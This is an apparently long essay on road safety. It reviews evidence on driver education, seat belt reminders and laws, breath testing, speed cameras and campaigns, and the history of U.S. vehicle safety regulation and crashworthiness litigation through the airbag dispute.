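Students do seem to learn from driving lessons. In DeKalb, those who took the long course did better than the others on a demanding road test. According to NHTSA's review of research on teenage drivers, knowledge and skills improved, but nobody has established that this leads to safer driving in the long run.

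One reason may be that most crashes depend on drivers' choices rather than their skills. A teenager who can brake well may still drive too fast with friends in the car. The researcher Patricia Waller asked whether driving teachers should answer for students' ability to drive adequately or for how they actually drive. Students often take a course mainly to get a licence, and a few hours of safety advice have to compete with the influence of their friends and their own temperament. Williams and colleagues compare driver education with short school courses on alcohol, tobacco and drugs, which have also largely failed.

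Driver education courses also provide little teaching. In a recent British trial, new drivers had practised for more than 70 hours by the time they passed their test, so the six hours behind the wheel in the old American course would add little. Collision risk in the trial fell as drivers gained months of experience, after allowing for their age and mileage. Experience may teach people to spot trouble in a way that short courses do not, but they have to get it on the road, where they can crash.

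Some lessons may make drivers overconfident. Several studies found that young people, especially men, who had learned advanced manoeuvres such as skid control crashed more than comparable drivers who had not. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) adds that such skills fade quickly, while the confidence leads drivers to take more risks. Racing drivers have worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers of the same age, sex and mileage. But people who enjoy speed are more likely to take up racing, so the comparison shows only that skill doesn't guarantee safety. The evidence on skid courses is mixed, as a 2013 review of eight studies of advanced courses found better car handling but no change in crash rates.

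Instructors have responded by teaching drivers their limits. Farmer and Wells tested a 90-minute course in Maryland that uses a car on a hydraulic frame. The car loses its grip at 10 to 20 miles per hour, so that students learn how easily they can lose control. *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, a review from an Australian university, found limited evidence that courses in judgement reduce risk more than courses in technique alone, though many of the evaluations it covers had poor samples or unsuitable comparison groups.

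### The case for driver education

The Maryland trial also shows how comparing drivers who take a course with those who decline it can mislead. The researchers picked about half of a driving school's recent graduates at random and offered them the skid course free. Graduates who got the offer had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, and those who didn't had 8.6. But only 234 of the 1,481 who got the offer completed the course. Those 234 had 6.7 crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 9.1 for those who turned it down, so comparing only those two groups would suggest that the course had cut crashes by about a quarter.

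There were only 12 crashes among the course-takers, so chance could explain part of the gap. The violation figures rest on more cases and are less likely to be due to chance. Course-takers had 19.0 moving violations per 100,000 days and decliners had 26.8, yet the group offered the course had more violations overall than the group not offered it. Most of the difference between takers and decliners probably existed before the course began.

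This problem affects the most favourable recent studies, since none assigned teenagers at random. *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations* (Shell, Newman and colleagues, 2015) covered all 151,880 Nebraska teenagers who received a provisional licence between 2003 and 2010. They could qualify either by taking a driver education course or by logging 50 hours of supervised driving. In the first year, 11.1 per cent of the course group crashed, against 12.9 per cent of the others, and the course group also had fewer injury crashes. These differences shrank in the second year but did not disappear.

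The researchers adjusted for sex, ethnicity, town or country, age at licensing and median neighbourhood income, but could not adjust for how careful the teenagers or their parents were. Their results suggest that this matters. Teenagers without the course had 1.21 times the odds of crashing in the first year, but 1.79 times the odds of a traffic violation and 2.45 times the odds of a drink-driving offence. Twenty classroom hours probably did not more than halve drink-driving while reducing crashes much less. It is more likely that families who pay for a course tend to have children who are less inclined to drink and drive.

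The AAA Foundation's *Evaluation of Beginner Driver Education Programs Studies in Manitoba and Oregon* (2014) found the same pattern in Oregon. Among 94,342 teenagers, those who had taken driver education had 4.3 per cent fewer collisions and 39.3 per cent fewer traffic convictions. But even before the course, those who planned to take it were more supportive of restrictions on new drivers. The Manitoba study did not measure crashes. Students there did better on a simulated drive and anticipated hazards better, but they still missed many of them.

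In Ohio, anyone who wants a licence before 18 must take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving instruction, log 50 hours of practice and hold a learner's permit for six months. None of this is required from age 18. Walshe and colleagues followed young people who first took the driving test there in 2018. After adjusting for neighbourhood income, neighbourhood education and test performance, they found that people licensed at 16 had 19 per cent fewer crashes in their first year than people licensed at 18.

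That is surprising, because 16-year-olds are normally the most dangerous new drivers. But the younger drivers also had more practice and faced restrictions on when they could drive, and the researchers had no data on mileage. People who got their licences between 21 and 24, nearly all without training, had almost the same crash rate as the 16-year-olds. The study could not test the training by itself, because hardly any of the older applicants had taken it. Walshe and colleagues call for a trial that does. They are right that the DeKalb results predate modern licensing rules, which could make early licensing less of a problem by restricting when young people drive.

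The best evidence that a compulsory course can work comes from Denmark, which in 1986 introduced a programme that included defensive driving and progressively harder practice on the road. Crashes among the drivers it affected fell by 35 per cent, compared with 17 per cent among drivers aged 25 to 54. Because the programme was compulsory, differences between people who volunteer for a course and those who don't can't explain the result. But the study did not adjust for the number of young drivers, so some of the difference could have come from young Danes driving less.

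A large randomised trial could test such claims, but it would be expensive. Williams and colleagues estimate that, if 20 per cent of new drivers crash in their first year, a trial would need 6,200 students in each group to detect a 10 per cent reduction in crashes and 25,000 in each to detect a 5 per cent reduction. They think 5 to 10 per cent is the most anyone could expect.

### The British trial of 2019 to 2025

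Britain recently ran a trial on roughly that scale. Helman and Weekley's *Driver2020* (2024) covers five voluntary schemes for drivers aged 17 to 24 that government advisers had identified as promising. Learners received a logbook app to encourage practice, online training in hazard perception (spotting danger early), or a class on safe driving. People who had just passed their test received either an app that scored their driving or materials to help them agree limits, such as not driving at night, with a parent or other mentor. The findings came out in November 2025 as the Department for Transport's *Driver 2020 evaluation*.

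The researchers randomly assigned the 28,521 people who registered to one of the schemes or to a control group. None of the five schemes reduced the collisions that drivers reported in their first year. Learners in the hazard-perception group had 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles and the control group had 0.045, a difference that chance could easily produce. The logbook did not increase practice either. Learners offered it averaged 72.0 hours before passing their test, and the control group averaged 72.4.

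Only 3 to 16 per cent of the people offered a scheme used it. If a scheme cut collisions by 20 per cent among its users and 16 per cent of people used it, collisions in the whole group would fall by only about 3 per cent, too small a change for this trial to detect. The trial is therefore fairly clear evidence about the effect of offering such help to young drivers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the help works when people use it. The pandemic also disrupted driving tests, and only 3,292 of the 16,214 learners completed all the surveys.

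The few who did use the hazard-perception training needed fewer attempts to pass the theory test and reported less speeding in their first three months. People who used the driving app reported more careless driving than the control group did, although the app's feedback may have made them more aware of their faults. Helman and Weekley compared users with people of similar age and mileage from the control group, but people who finish an optional safety course are probably more careful to begin with.

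Voluntary training is an active measure in Haddon's sense, and an unusually demanding one, because people have to sign up for it. Helman and Weekley note that governments have had more success with changes to the licensing system. These include a hazard-perception test that every learner must pass before driving alone, and graduated licensing, which at first restricts driving at night and with young passengers and reduces risk whether or not new drivers want to improve.

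## When do rules, enforcement and publicity change how people drive?

Besides teaching drivers, governments can advertise, pass laws, send out police or make car makers build a reminder into the car, and they have tried all of these to get people to wear seat belts. *Intelligent Seat Belt Reminders* (Lie, Krafft and colleagues, 2008) cites an American estimate that wearing a belt reduces a car occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent. But a manual belt works only if the occupant fastens it. According to *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (Waller, Li and colleagues, 1983), belt use in the United States had never risen above 25 to 30 per cent and had fallen to 12 to 15 per cent, although most people believed that belts saved lives.

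### Advertising the belt

In the early 1970s, a medium-sized American city had a cable television system designed for marketing studies, with two cables that let researchers send different advertisements to different homes. In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) used it to promote seat belts to half of the 13,000 subscribers, in prime time and as often as a major advertising campaign would run. The other half saw none of the messages. Belt use did not differ significantly between drivers from the two sets of homes.

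This is good evidence, because everyone lived in the same city under the same laws and police, and only the advertisements differed. Viewers may have talked to neighbours on the other cable, but a campaign that worked well should still have left a visible difference in belt use between the two groups. Haddon, one of the researchers, already favoured passive measures, but his views are unlikely to have much affected a count of fastened belts.

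Fleischer's *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (1972) had reported a similar result for free announcements on radio and television, based on 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews. Waller and colleagues tried a more intensive approach, showing volunteers carefully written messages about the risk of a crash and having them telephone 15 times to hear the message again. They watched whether the volunteers arrived and left wearing belts. The messages had no observable effect on belt use, but the people who heard them became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, if most people already believed in belts, one would expect a message to change opinions but not habits.

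More personal persuasion has worked at least once. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, randomly assigned 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt to either six weeks of automated text messages or a control group. Afterwards, 41 per cent of those sent the messages said they always wore a belt, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. These figures are self-reported, and nobody knows how many people kept the habit once the messages stopped.

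### The car that would not start

From January 1972, most new American cars had a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 5,600 cars from the 1972 model year and found 18 per cent of drivers belted in cars with the buzzer and 16 per cent in cars without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners had found they could silence the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. In rental cars, where drivers are less likely to tamper with the belts, a government study found about half of drivers belted in cars with a buzzer and 23 per cent in cars without one.

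The 1974 starter interlock that Baker and Haddon described was meant to defeat these tricks by letting the engine start only if the driver sat down before fastening the belt. It roughly doubled belt use, and the share of drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose from 7 per cent in 1973 cars with the buzzer to 48 per cent with the interlock, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). No advertising campaign had raised belt use nearly as much, but the gain shrank as owners disconnected the device.

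Drivers hated the interlock. *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag (Albaum 2005), records that by October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98 per cent were hostile. Car makers had had only about six months to fit interlocks, and newspapers told of motorists stranded by faulty ones. In August 1974, after a debate full of such stories and appeals to individual liberty, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement.

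Congress let NHTSA keep a light and a chime lasting no more than eight seconds. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore belts with the new chime, compared with 12.8 per cent with no reminder. The law had ended the version that worked, and the ineffective chime was still the federal standard thirty years later.

The interlock failed for political reasons, probably largely because of its timing. Few Americans wore belts in 1974 and no state required them to, so the device forced most owners to do something they had not chosen. NHTSA had also introduced it with hardly any field trials.

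### Making it an offence

The Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1970, with a fine of 20 Australian dollars. Belt use reached 75 per cent in cities and 64 per cent in rural areas. Over the first nine months, car occupant deaths were 24 per cent lower than a year earlier in metropolitan Victoria and 13 per cent lower in rural areas. New South Wales soon followed. Belt use there rose three- or fourfold, and occupant deaths in 1972 were about 25 per cent below the ten-year trend.

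These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in deaths. But the fall is roughly as large as the rise in belt use would lead us to expect. If a belt reduces the risk of death by 45 per cent and belt use rises from 20 to 75 per cent, deaths should fall from 91 per cent to about 66 per cent of what they would be if nobody wore a belt, a drop of 27 per cent.

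According to Waller and colleagues, Britain's seat belt law raised belt use from between 30 and 40 per cent to 95 per cent or more. American states adopted belt laws from the mid-1980s, after a federal rule gave car makers a reason to lobby for them. Many of these were secondary laws, under which police may ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Surveys in 2002 found that belt use was 80 per cent in places with primary laws, which let police stop a car for the belt alone, and 69 per cent elsewhere. Some of that 11-point gap may not be due to the law, because states that pass stricter laws may have had more willing drivers to begin with. The surveys also found belt use about 6 points higher where the fine and court costs totalled at least 30 dollars.

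Police have to enforce such laws visibly. In 1993 North Carolina adopted a Canadian model that combined trained officers, publicised crackdowns and surveys of belt use before and after. The state's programme, "Click It or Ticket", spread to most other states, and the Transportation Research Board credits stronger laws and campaigns of this kind with most of the gains in belt use in the 1990s.

### A reminder that keeps going

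In the mid-1990s about 90 per cent of Swedes in front seats wore belts, but only about 40 per cent of the car occupants who died had been wearing one. A group from government, industry, insurance and research at first assumed that more public information was needed, but it commissioned a study of people who did not wear belts instead of starting a campaign. Almost none of them needed persuading, since most liked seat belts and usually said that the trip was short or that they forgot. Trafikverket's *Seat Belt Reminders*, an account by the Swedish transport agency, puts the genuine opponents at 2.5 per cent of non-users, while Lie and colleagues put them at about 1 per cent.

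The group therefore specified a better reminder. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, adopted a version of it. From 2002, it gave extra points to cars with a light and a loud sound that lasted at least 90 seconds. Car makers wanted the points, and by 2005 more than half of new cars sold in the European Union had the reminder.

Lie and colleagues tested in-car seat-belt reminders by having one trained observer note car models and belt use at traffic lights. In five Swedish cities, 82.3 per cent of 1,626 drivers without a reminder wore belts, compared with 98.9 per cent of 734 drivers with one. Across seven countries the figures were 85.8 and 97.5 per cent, which suggests that the reminder gets about four in five of those who would otherwise drive unbelted to wear a belt. In Brussels, where belt use was lowest, the figures were 69.6 and 92.6 per cent.

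The two groups drove different models, which weakens the comparison. The cars with reminders included a Saab and three Volvos, while those without included neither make. People who buy Volvos may be unusually keen on safety, and the researchers did not adjust for drivers' age, sex or income. A study of Hondas built before and after the company added a reminder found that belt use rose from 84 to 90 per cent, equivalent to about three in eight non-wearers buckling up. In a field study for NHTSA, American reminders raised belt use by 3 to 4 points from a base of 85 per cent, or about a quarter of non-wearers. The European figure is probably somewhat high, but all of these reminders did better than the eight-second chime.

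Drivers also tolerate reminders. In a survey the insurance institute ran decades after the interlock, more than 80 per cent favoured stronger reminders and 32 per cent favoured an interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. A reminder helps people do what they already intend to do, and the few who object can put up with the noise and drive on.

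### The chance of getting caught

Drink-driving is harder to deal with because the driver may not want to comply. Police catch few offenders. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* cites estimates of one arrest for every 300 to 1,000 drunk trips in the United States. At that rate, someone who drove drunk once a week could expect an arrest every 6 to 19 years.

In the simplest model of deterrence, a driver compares the benefit of a trip with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the fine for drunk driving is $1,000 and the chance of paying it is one in 1,000, the expected cost of driving home drunk is $1, much less than a taxi. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost to $2. If the driver instead comes to believe that the chance is one in 20, the expected cost rises to $50 with the original fine. Few people do this calculation, but it shows why a modest penalty that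 seems likely can deter more than a harsh one that seems unlikely.

Drivers respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, which they judge partly by the policing they see, as *Scheduling optimisation of alcohol test sites* notes. In random breath testing, police stop drivers without suspecting them of anything, so thousands of sober people see the checkpoints and tell their friends. Testing aimed at likely places and drivers catches more offenders. In South Australia, it found 29 drink-drivers per 1,000 tests, compared with 5.7 without targeting. But the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Compulsory Breath Testing* (2017) reports a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies, in which testing all drivers reduced crashes more than testing only some. A police force that judged its checkpoints by arrests could therefore easily choose the kind that prevents fewer crashes.

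New South Wales introduced random breath testing in December 1982, and road deaths fell 23 per cent the following year. An economic downturn can also reduce deaths, because people drive less. Thomson and Mavrolefterou's *Assessing the effectiveness of random breath testing* linked about 42 per cent of the fall in driver deaths to the testing, after allowing for the economy and other factors.

British ministers, who had not adopted random testing, cited a comparison less favourable to it. Between 1983 and 1989 the share of killed drivers who were over the limit fell from 36 to 33 per cent in New South Wales and from 28 to 19 per cent in Great Britain, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. But the comparison starts after the testing had begun, so it leaves out the immediate effect. The British figures do show that drink-driving can also fall without random testing.

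The effect fades when police reduce enforcement. Homel (1986), in *Policing the drink driver*, surveyed drivers within months of the change, re-interviewed 185 who drank, and concluded that deterrence is unstable and depends on continual, visible enforcement. Later figures fit this conclusion. The reduction in single-vehicle night crashes, many of which involve alcohol, shrank from 26 per cent initially to 3 per cent in 1989. Police had begun testing far more drivers from late 1987, and by 1992 the reduction was back to 22 per cent.

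### How much do crashes fall?

In *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues (2022) collected 35 systematic reviews and graded the quality of their methods. Of the 11 on enforcement, they rated four moderate, three low and four critically low. The camera figures below come from the College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, which summarises a meta-analysis of 51 studies, and from Høye's (2014) meta-analysis, *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*. Section control means cameras that measure a car's average speed between two points.

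| Measure | Change in crashes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving checkpoints | −17% (−14% after correcting for unpublished studies) | 40 studies; review rated low (Fisa and colleagues) |
| Random breath testing | −22% fatal, −16% injury | 12 studies (New Zealand Ministry of Justice) |
| Speed cameras | −19% all, −21% severe or fatal | 51 studies (College of Policing) |
| Section control | −30% all, −56% fatal or serious | only 4 studies (Høye) |
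| Lower alcohol limits for young drivers | −11% to −33% | 6 studies (Fisa and colleagues) |

Hardly any of these studies assigned drivers or roads at random, so the results, particularly for cameras, are prone to regression to the mean. Suppose a hundred junctions average five crashes a year each. In any year a few will have ten through bad luck. If a council puts cameras at those few, crashes there will probably fall back towards five, and the cameras will seem to have halved them. TransportXtra explains that evaluators overstate the benefit when they use the bad years as their baseline. Høye found a 51 per cent fall in fatal crashes near speed cameras but warned that regression to the mean could be the reason. She saw no sign of this problem in her estimate of a fall of about 20 per cent for all crashes.

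Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* covers 28 studies that measured crashes. All of them found fewer crashes after cameras were installed, most by 14 to 25 per cent near the sites. The reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best and chose not to calculate an average. The agreement between the studies is reassuring, but they could also agree because most of them shared the same bias.

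Enforcement can also backfire. One review of red-light cameras found 15 per cent more crashes overall, with 10 per cent fewer right-angle collisions but 40 per cent more rear-end ones, presumably because drivers brake sharply. However, Fisa and colleagues rated that review's quality critically low, and a better review found fewer crashes with casualties.

A 2011 review of 34 studies in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand found lower crash rates among teenagers under graduated licensing, for every type of crash. All the studies were observational, so other improvements in the places that adopted these rules may explain some of the difference. Some of the benefit presumably comes from teenagers driving less, especially at night. In DeKalb County, by contrast, the driving courses put more teenagers on the road.

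### Publicity with and without police

Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa, in *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents*, pooled 67 studies and found that crashes fell by 9 per cent on average during campaigns. Most of these campaigns included something besides advertising, which may explain why the result differs from the cable television result. Vaa, Assum and colleagues (2004) found that campaigns using only television, radio and newspapers had no effect on accidents, and that police enforcement helped to explain which campaigns worked. Hoekstra and Wegman (2011) report that adding enforcement or education brings a reduction of more than 10 per cent. The 9 per cent figure and the 2004 findings are not fully independent, because two researchers worked on both analyses.

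Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), in *A systematic review*, provide the main evidence on the other side. Among 19 studies of campaigns against drink-driving, the median reduction in crashes was 15.1 per cent in those that isolated the effect of the media and 8.6 per cent in those that combined it with enforcement. But several studies in the first group took place where police were already breath-testing drivers and using speed cameras, and the researchers used statistical modelling to separate out the effect of advertising. These studies show that advertising may add something to strong enforcement, but not that it works without it. When the review pooled the seven studies that could be combined, the relative risk of an alcohol-related injury or death was 1.00, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.06.

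Publicity probably works better alongside enforcement because it then tells drivers something new. Most people already believe that seat belts save lives, so an advertisement repeating this doesn't change what they do on their next trip. If it announces that police will be ticketing unbelted drivers this month, they have a new reason to buckle up, and they can see for themselves whether the police are there. The advertisement also reaches people who never pass a checkpoint. New South Wales spent millions of dollars advertising random breath testing, while Tasmania introduced it at nearly the same time with intensive policing but almost no paid publicity. Tasmania's serious crashes fell at first, but researchers could detect no benefit after about three months. The state had so few crashes that they might have missed a lasting benefit.

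### Costs and objections

Laws that let police stop drivers also let them choose whom to stop. American opponents of primary belt laws have argued that they give police another pretext for stopping Black drivers. Checkpoints that test everyone, and cameras that photograph every speeding car, leave individual officers less discretion. They do not remove the problem, because someone still decides where to put them, and a flat fine takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. Some countries, including Finland, therefore link certain fines to income.

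Many drivers suspect that speed cameras exist to raise money. The College of Policing reports that estimated benefits exceed costs by at least three to one, though the economic studies differ too much to combine. Hidden cameras did no better than visible ones at reducing speeding or crashes. An authority accused of chasing revenue can therefore make its cameras easy to see and expect little or no loss of safety, though it would collect less in fines.

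Others object to the coercion itself. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection to measures that force behaviour, including interlocks and belt laws, by about two to one. This supports using passive measures where they exist, but such measures do less to protect drunk drivers' victims, who did not choose the risk.

Effects that depend on compulsion also tend to end when the compulsion does. Some courts make convicted drink-drivers use an ignition interlock that tests their breath, and reviewers found no lasting benefit once the device was removed. Police therefore have to keep paying for checkpoints. It is uncertain whether poorer countries can do so, because 33 of the 35 reviews that Fisa and colleagues collected drew only on high-income countries. One encouraging result is that deaths fell 17 per cent on four main roads in Kampala after Uganda increased the police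 presence, according to *Road Traffic Injury Prevention Initiatives*.

### The drivers who still don't buckle up

Drivers' behaviour can clearly change a lot. Observers recorded 14 per cent belt use in American front seats in 1983, and by 2024 the rate was more than six times as high, according to IIHS's *Seat belts*. The best-supported methods are belt laws that police visibly enforce and reminders that continue until the driver buckles up. Breath testing and speed cameras almost certainly reduce crashes too, though probably by somewhat less than the published averages. Graduated licensing probably also reduces crashes. Advertising by itself has the weakest record.

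Even where most people wear seat belts, those who don't can make up a large share of deaths. Lie and colleagues report that 92 per cent of Swedes wore belts but that almost 40 per cent of the car occupants who died did not. If both figures describe the same population, an unbelted occupant was nearly eight times as likely to die as a belted one. The belt itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so most of the difference must come from who the unbelted are and how they travel. They are probably more likely to speed or drink, and laws and campaigns have had the most trouble reaching them. In the United States in 2023, about half of the people aged 13 and over who died in passenger vehicles were unbelted, although fewer than one in six front-seat occupants now travel without a belt.

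## How did car makers become answerable for crash protection?

In October 1961 John Gordon, the president of General Motors, complained to the National Safety Congress about "self-styled experts" who wanted federal rules to make cars crashproof. He called the idea of abandoning driver education in favour of redesigning cars "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". Car makers had long argued that drivers and roads caused accidents, and state governments, which were then responsible for vehicle safety, had accepted this, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). The federal government already regulated safety on railways, ships and aircraft, but a company could legally sell a car with a rigid steering shaft pointing at the driver.

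Gordon was right that nobody could build a crashproof car, but injury researchers were asking only for cars that made crashes less deadly.

### Nader and the Senate hearings

On 30 November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had advised the Labor Department on road safety, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. In its first chapter, he accused General Motors of selling a car, the 1960 to 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, that could lose rear grip on bends and roll over. In the rest of the book he attacked the three Es. He argued that "education" and "enforcement" had come to focus on the motorist and "engineering" on the highway, so the slogan left out the car.

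He repeated the argument to a Senate subcommittee in February 1966. Even if people were drunk or looking out of the window, he said, the car should give them and anyone they hit a second line of defence. Like Haddon, he preferred passive measures.

The National Safety Council replied that it had raised the issue of vehicle design since 1924, and that car industry money covered only about 14 per cent of its spending on traffic safety. It also objected that Nader had ignored whether people would wear seat belts, without which better car design could not be fully effective. The objection was fair, since few Americans wore them. Nader's chapter on the Corvair has also held up poorly, since NHTSA tested the car in 1972 and found that it handled no worse than similar cars of its time. But his main argument, about what happens to people after a driver loses control, doesn't depend on why the driver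 lost it.

General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, but they found nothing to use against him. In March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised to the subcommittee and said he had not known about the investigation, as Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reported. The episode greatly helped the book, which then became a best-seller.

A rising death rate, as well as the scandal, helped push Congress to act. Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles had fallen for decades but rose from 5.3 in 1962 to 5.7 in 1964, so defenders of the old programme could no longer point to a falling rate. Nader preferred to count deaths per head, which had fallen only slightly, from 26.1 per 100,000 people in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964.

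Officials had also begun to doubt that a few bad drivers caused most of the harm. Commerce Secretary John Connor cited a government analysis that found the drivers in crashes were almost entirely different each year. Taking everyone with two or more accidents in a year off the road would have had almost no effect on the number of accidents the next year.

### The 1966 Act

President Lyndon Johnson's administration first proposed a bill that would have allowed but not required the government to set vehicle standards, starting with 1970 models. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who led the subcommittee, asked whether the country would watch 50 million more unregulated cars leave the factories before then.

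The industry offered to regulate itself. Time reported that John Bugas, a vice president of Ford, proposed a safety board of four car company presidents and an outside chairman. He suggested that the companies would already have pooled their safety research if they had not feared antitrust prosecution. The next day Senator Warren Magnuson read out a letter from the government's antitrust chief, who wrote that antitrust law had never barred agreements to develop safety devices. The chief added that the Justice Department was investigating the car makers for working together "to suppress, not to promote" devices that cut pollution. Bugas did not persuade the senators, who were already sceptical.

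Congress made the standards mandatory through the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which passed with no votes against it in either house. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966 and called safety "a normal cost of doing business". The same day he signed a companion law that set up state programmes for licensing, vehicle inspection and accident records, so Congress added duties for car makers without abandoning efforts to improve driving.

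The system for vehicles works in five steps:

1. NHTSA issues a standard that sets how a car must perform in a test and leaves the design to the maker. Standard 204, for example, limits how far the steering column may move back towards the driver, to 5 inches, when a car hits a barrier at 30 miles per hour.
2. The maker tests its own cars and certifies that they comply, with a permanent label on the frame of the driver's door. NHTSA does not approve a car before it goes on sale, whereas in Europe a public authority has to approve each new type.
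3. NHTSA buys some of the new cars from dealers and tests them.
4. It also studies crash records and complaints from owners, and investigates possible defects. A car can pass every test and still have wheels that crack.
5. If NHTSA finds a dangerous defect or a car that fails a standard, it can press the maker to recall the model or order it to. The maker has to tell the owners and, since 1974, repair the cars free.

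Car makers had recalled cars before the Act, but often quietly, and dealers were sometimes casual about telling customers. In 1966 Chrysler recalled 16,700 cars to find about 250 faulty wheels. General Motors recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a splash plate, because frozen slush could jam the accelerator. The recall cost General Motors 3 million dollars, or 2 dollars a car.

Self-certification lets companies sell new models without waiting for an inspector, but it also means that NHTSA may discover a fault only when thousands of people are driving the car. A recall is then an active measure, because it works only if owners bring their cars in. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a report for Congress (Canis, 2020), makers completed 67 per cent of the repairs for recalls between 2010 and 2014. The largest recall covered more than 63 million airbags made by the Japanese company Takata, some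 of which could burst and throw metal at drivers and passengers. Five years after NHTSA ordered the recall, owners were still driving with nearly 16 million of the airbags. Canis adds that in both 2015 and 2018 the Transportation Department's inspector general found problems in the office that investigates defects.

### A crash the maker did not cause

The Act gave the government power to regulate car makers but did not settle whether an injured driver could sue one. American courts had long held makers liable when a defect, such as a wheel that collapsed, caused an accident. They were much less willing to hold a maker liable for a car that injured people badly in an accident it had not caused.

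Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan in February 1964 when a head-on collision pushed the steering mechanism back into his head. The steering shaft was solid and ran from just ahead of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver. Larsen sued General Motors, claiming that this design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safe or safer to occupy in a collision, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

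The appeal led to the crashworthiness doctrine, which the Eighth Circuit set out in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). General Motors accepted that a car must be reasonably safe for its intended use, but argued that this did not include collisions, even foreseeable ones. Another federal appeals court had accepted this argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966). The judges in Larsen's case thought it unrealistic, because people cannot drive on public roads without some risk of a collision. They cited estimates, one from an article Haddon had co-written, that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. Collisions are therefore foreseeable "with or without fault of the user", and a maker has to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

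Reasonable care means weighing how likely and how serious a harm is against the burden of preventing it. The Eighth Circuit said that makers need not build a crashproof car, or one that floats. A maker is liable only for the injury that its faulty design adds. Suppose a driver runs off the road and would have suffered $20,000 of harm in a reasonably designed car, but a bad steering column raises the harm to $500,000. The maker is liable for $480,000. General Motors objected that juries would struggle to separate the two amounts, and the judges answered that juries already divided damages in other kinds of cases.

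The company also argued that safety standards should come from the new federal Act. But under the Act, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. The judges therefore treated federal standards as a minimum. They decided only that Larsen could take his claim to trial, not whether the Corvair's steering was defective. Other courts gradually adopted their reasoning, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled that decision in 1977.

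If this duty covered every foreseeable crash, makers would have to build the crashproof car that the *Larsen* judges had said nobody could demand. Drivers have found "just about every conceivable way of wrecking an automobile", as the judges put it in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974). The test is therefore whether the design creates an unreasonable risk. In *Dreisonstok*, people were injured when a Volkswagen van hit a pole. They lost because the court compared the van with other vehicles of its type, in which passengers also sat close to the front.

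### How much the driver's fault counts

Courts disagree about what should happen when the injured person also caused the crash. Nicholas Green was paralysed in 2006 when his Ford Explorer left the road, hit a guardrail and rolled over. He blamed the seat belt system for making his injuries worse and asked a federal court to keep the jury from hearing about his own driving. The question went to the Indiana Supreme Court, which decided in *Green v. Ford Motor Company* (2011) that jurors may hear such evidence, but may reduce the damages only if they find that the driver's fault was a proximate (roughly, a direct and foreseeable) cause of the injuries he is claiming for, and not merely of the crash.

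Most American courts that have considered the question also let juries take the driver's fault into account when setting damages. In *Donze v. General Motors* (2017), however, the South Carolina Supreme Court held that a plaintiff's negligence does not reduce damages in these cases, and that even someone allegedly intoxicated could sue. In the example above, if a jury put a quarter of the fault on the driver, the maker would pay 360,000 dollars in Indiana and 480,000 in South Carolina.

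South Carolina's rule fits *Larsen* better. Car makers owe this duty because people will crash, often through their own fault, so reducing damages for that fault weakens the protection. But a sober buyer may not see why they should pay more for a car to cover a drunk driver's full damages. The Indiana Supreme Court saw a logical appeal in treating the added injury separately, although state legislation required it to compare everyone's fault.

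### Twenty years of argument about airbags

The longest dispute was over whether the government should require protection that works automatically, through either an airbag or a belt fixed to the door that wraps around the occupant as the door closes. Justice Byron White traced the history, which included about 60 official notices, in the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). The table also includes the rule that followed.

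| Year | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Department of Transportation | Proposed automatic protection in new cars |
| 1972 | NHTSA | Required it in the front seats of cars built after August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress | Banned the belt interlock and gave itself a veto over rules that went beyond belts |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman | Suspended the requirement and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars |
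| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams | Restored it, from 1982 models for large cars and 1984 for all |
| 1981 | NHTSA, under a new administration | Cancelled it |
| 1983 | Supreme Court | Rejected NHTSA's reasons for cancelling it |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole | Required it again, phased in over four years from September 1986 |

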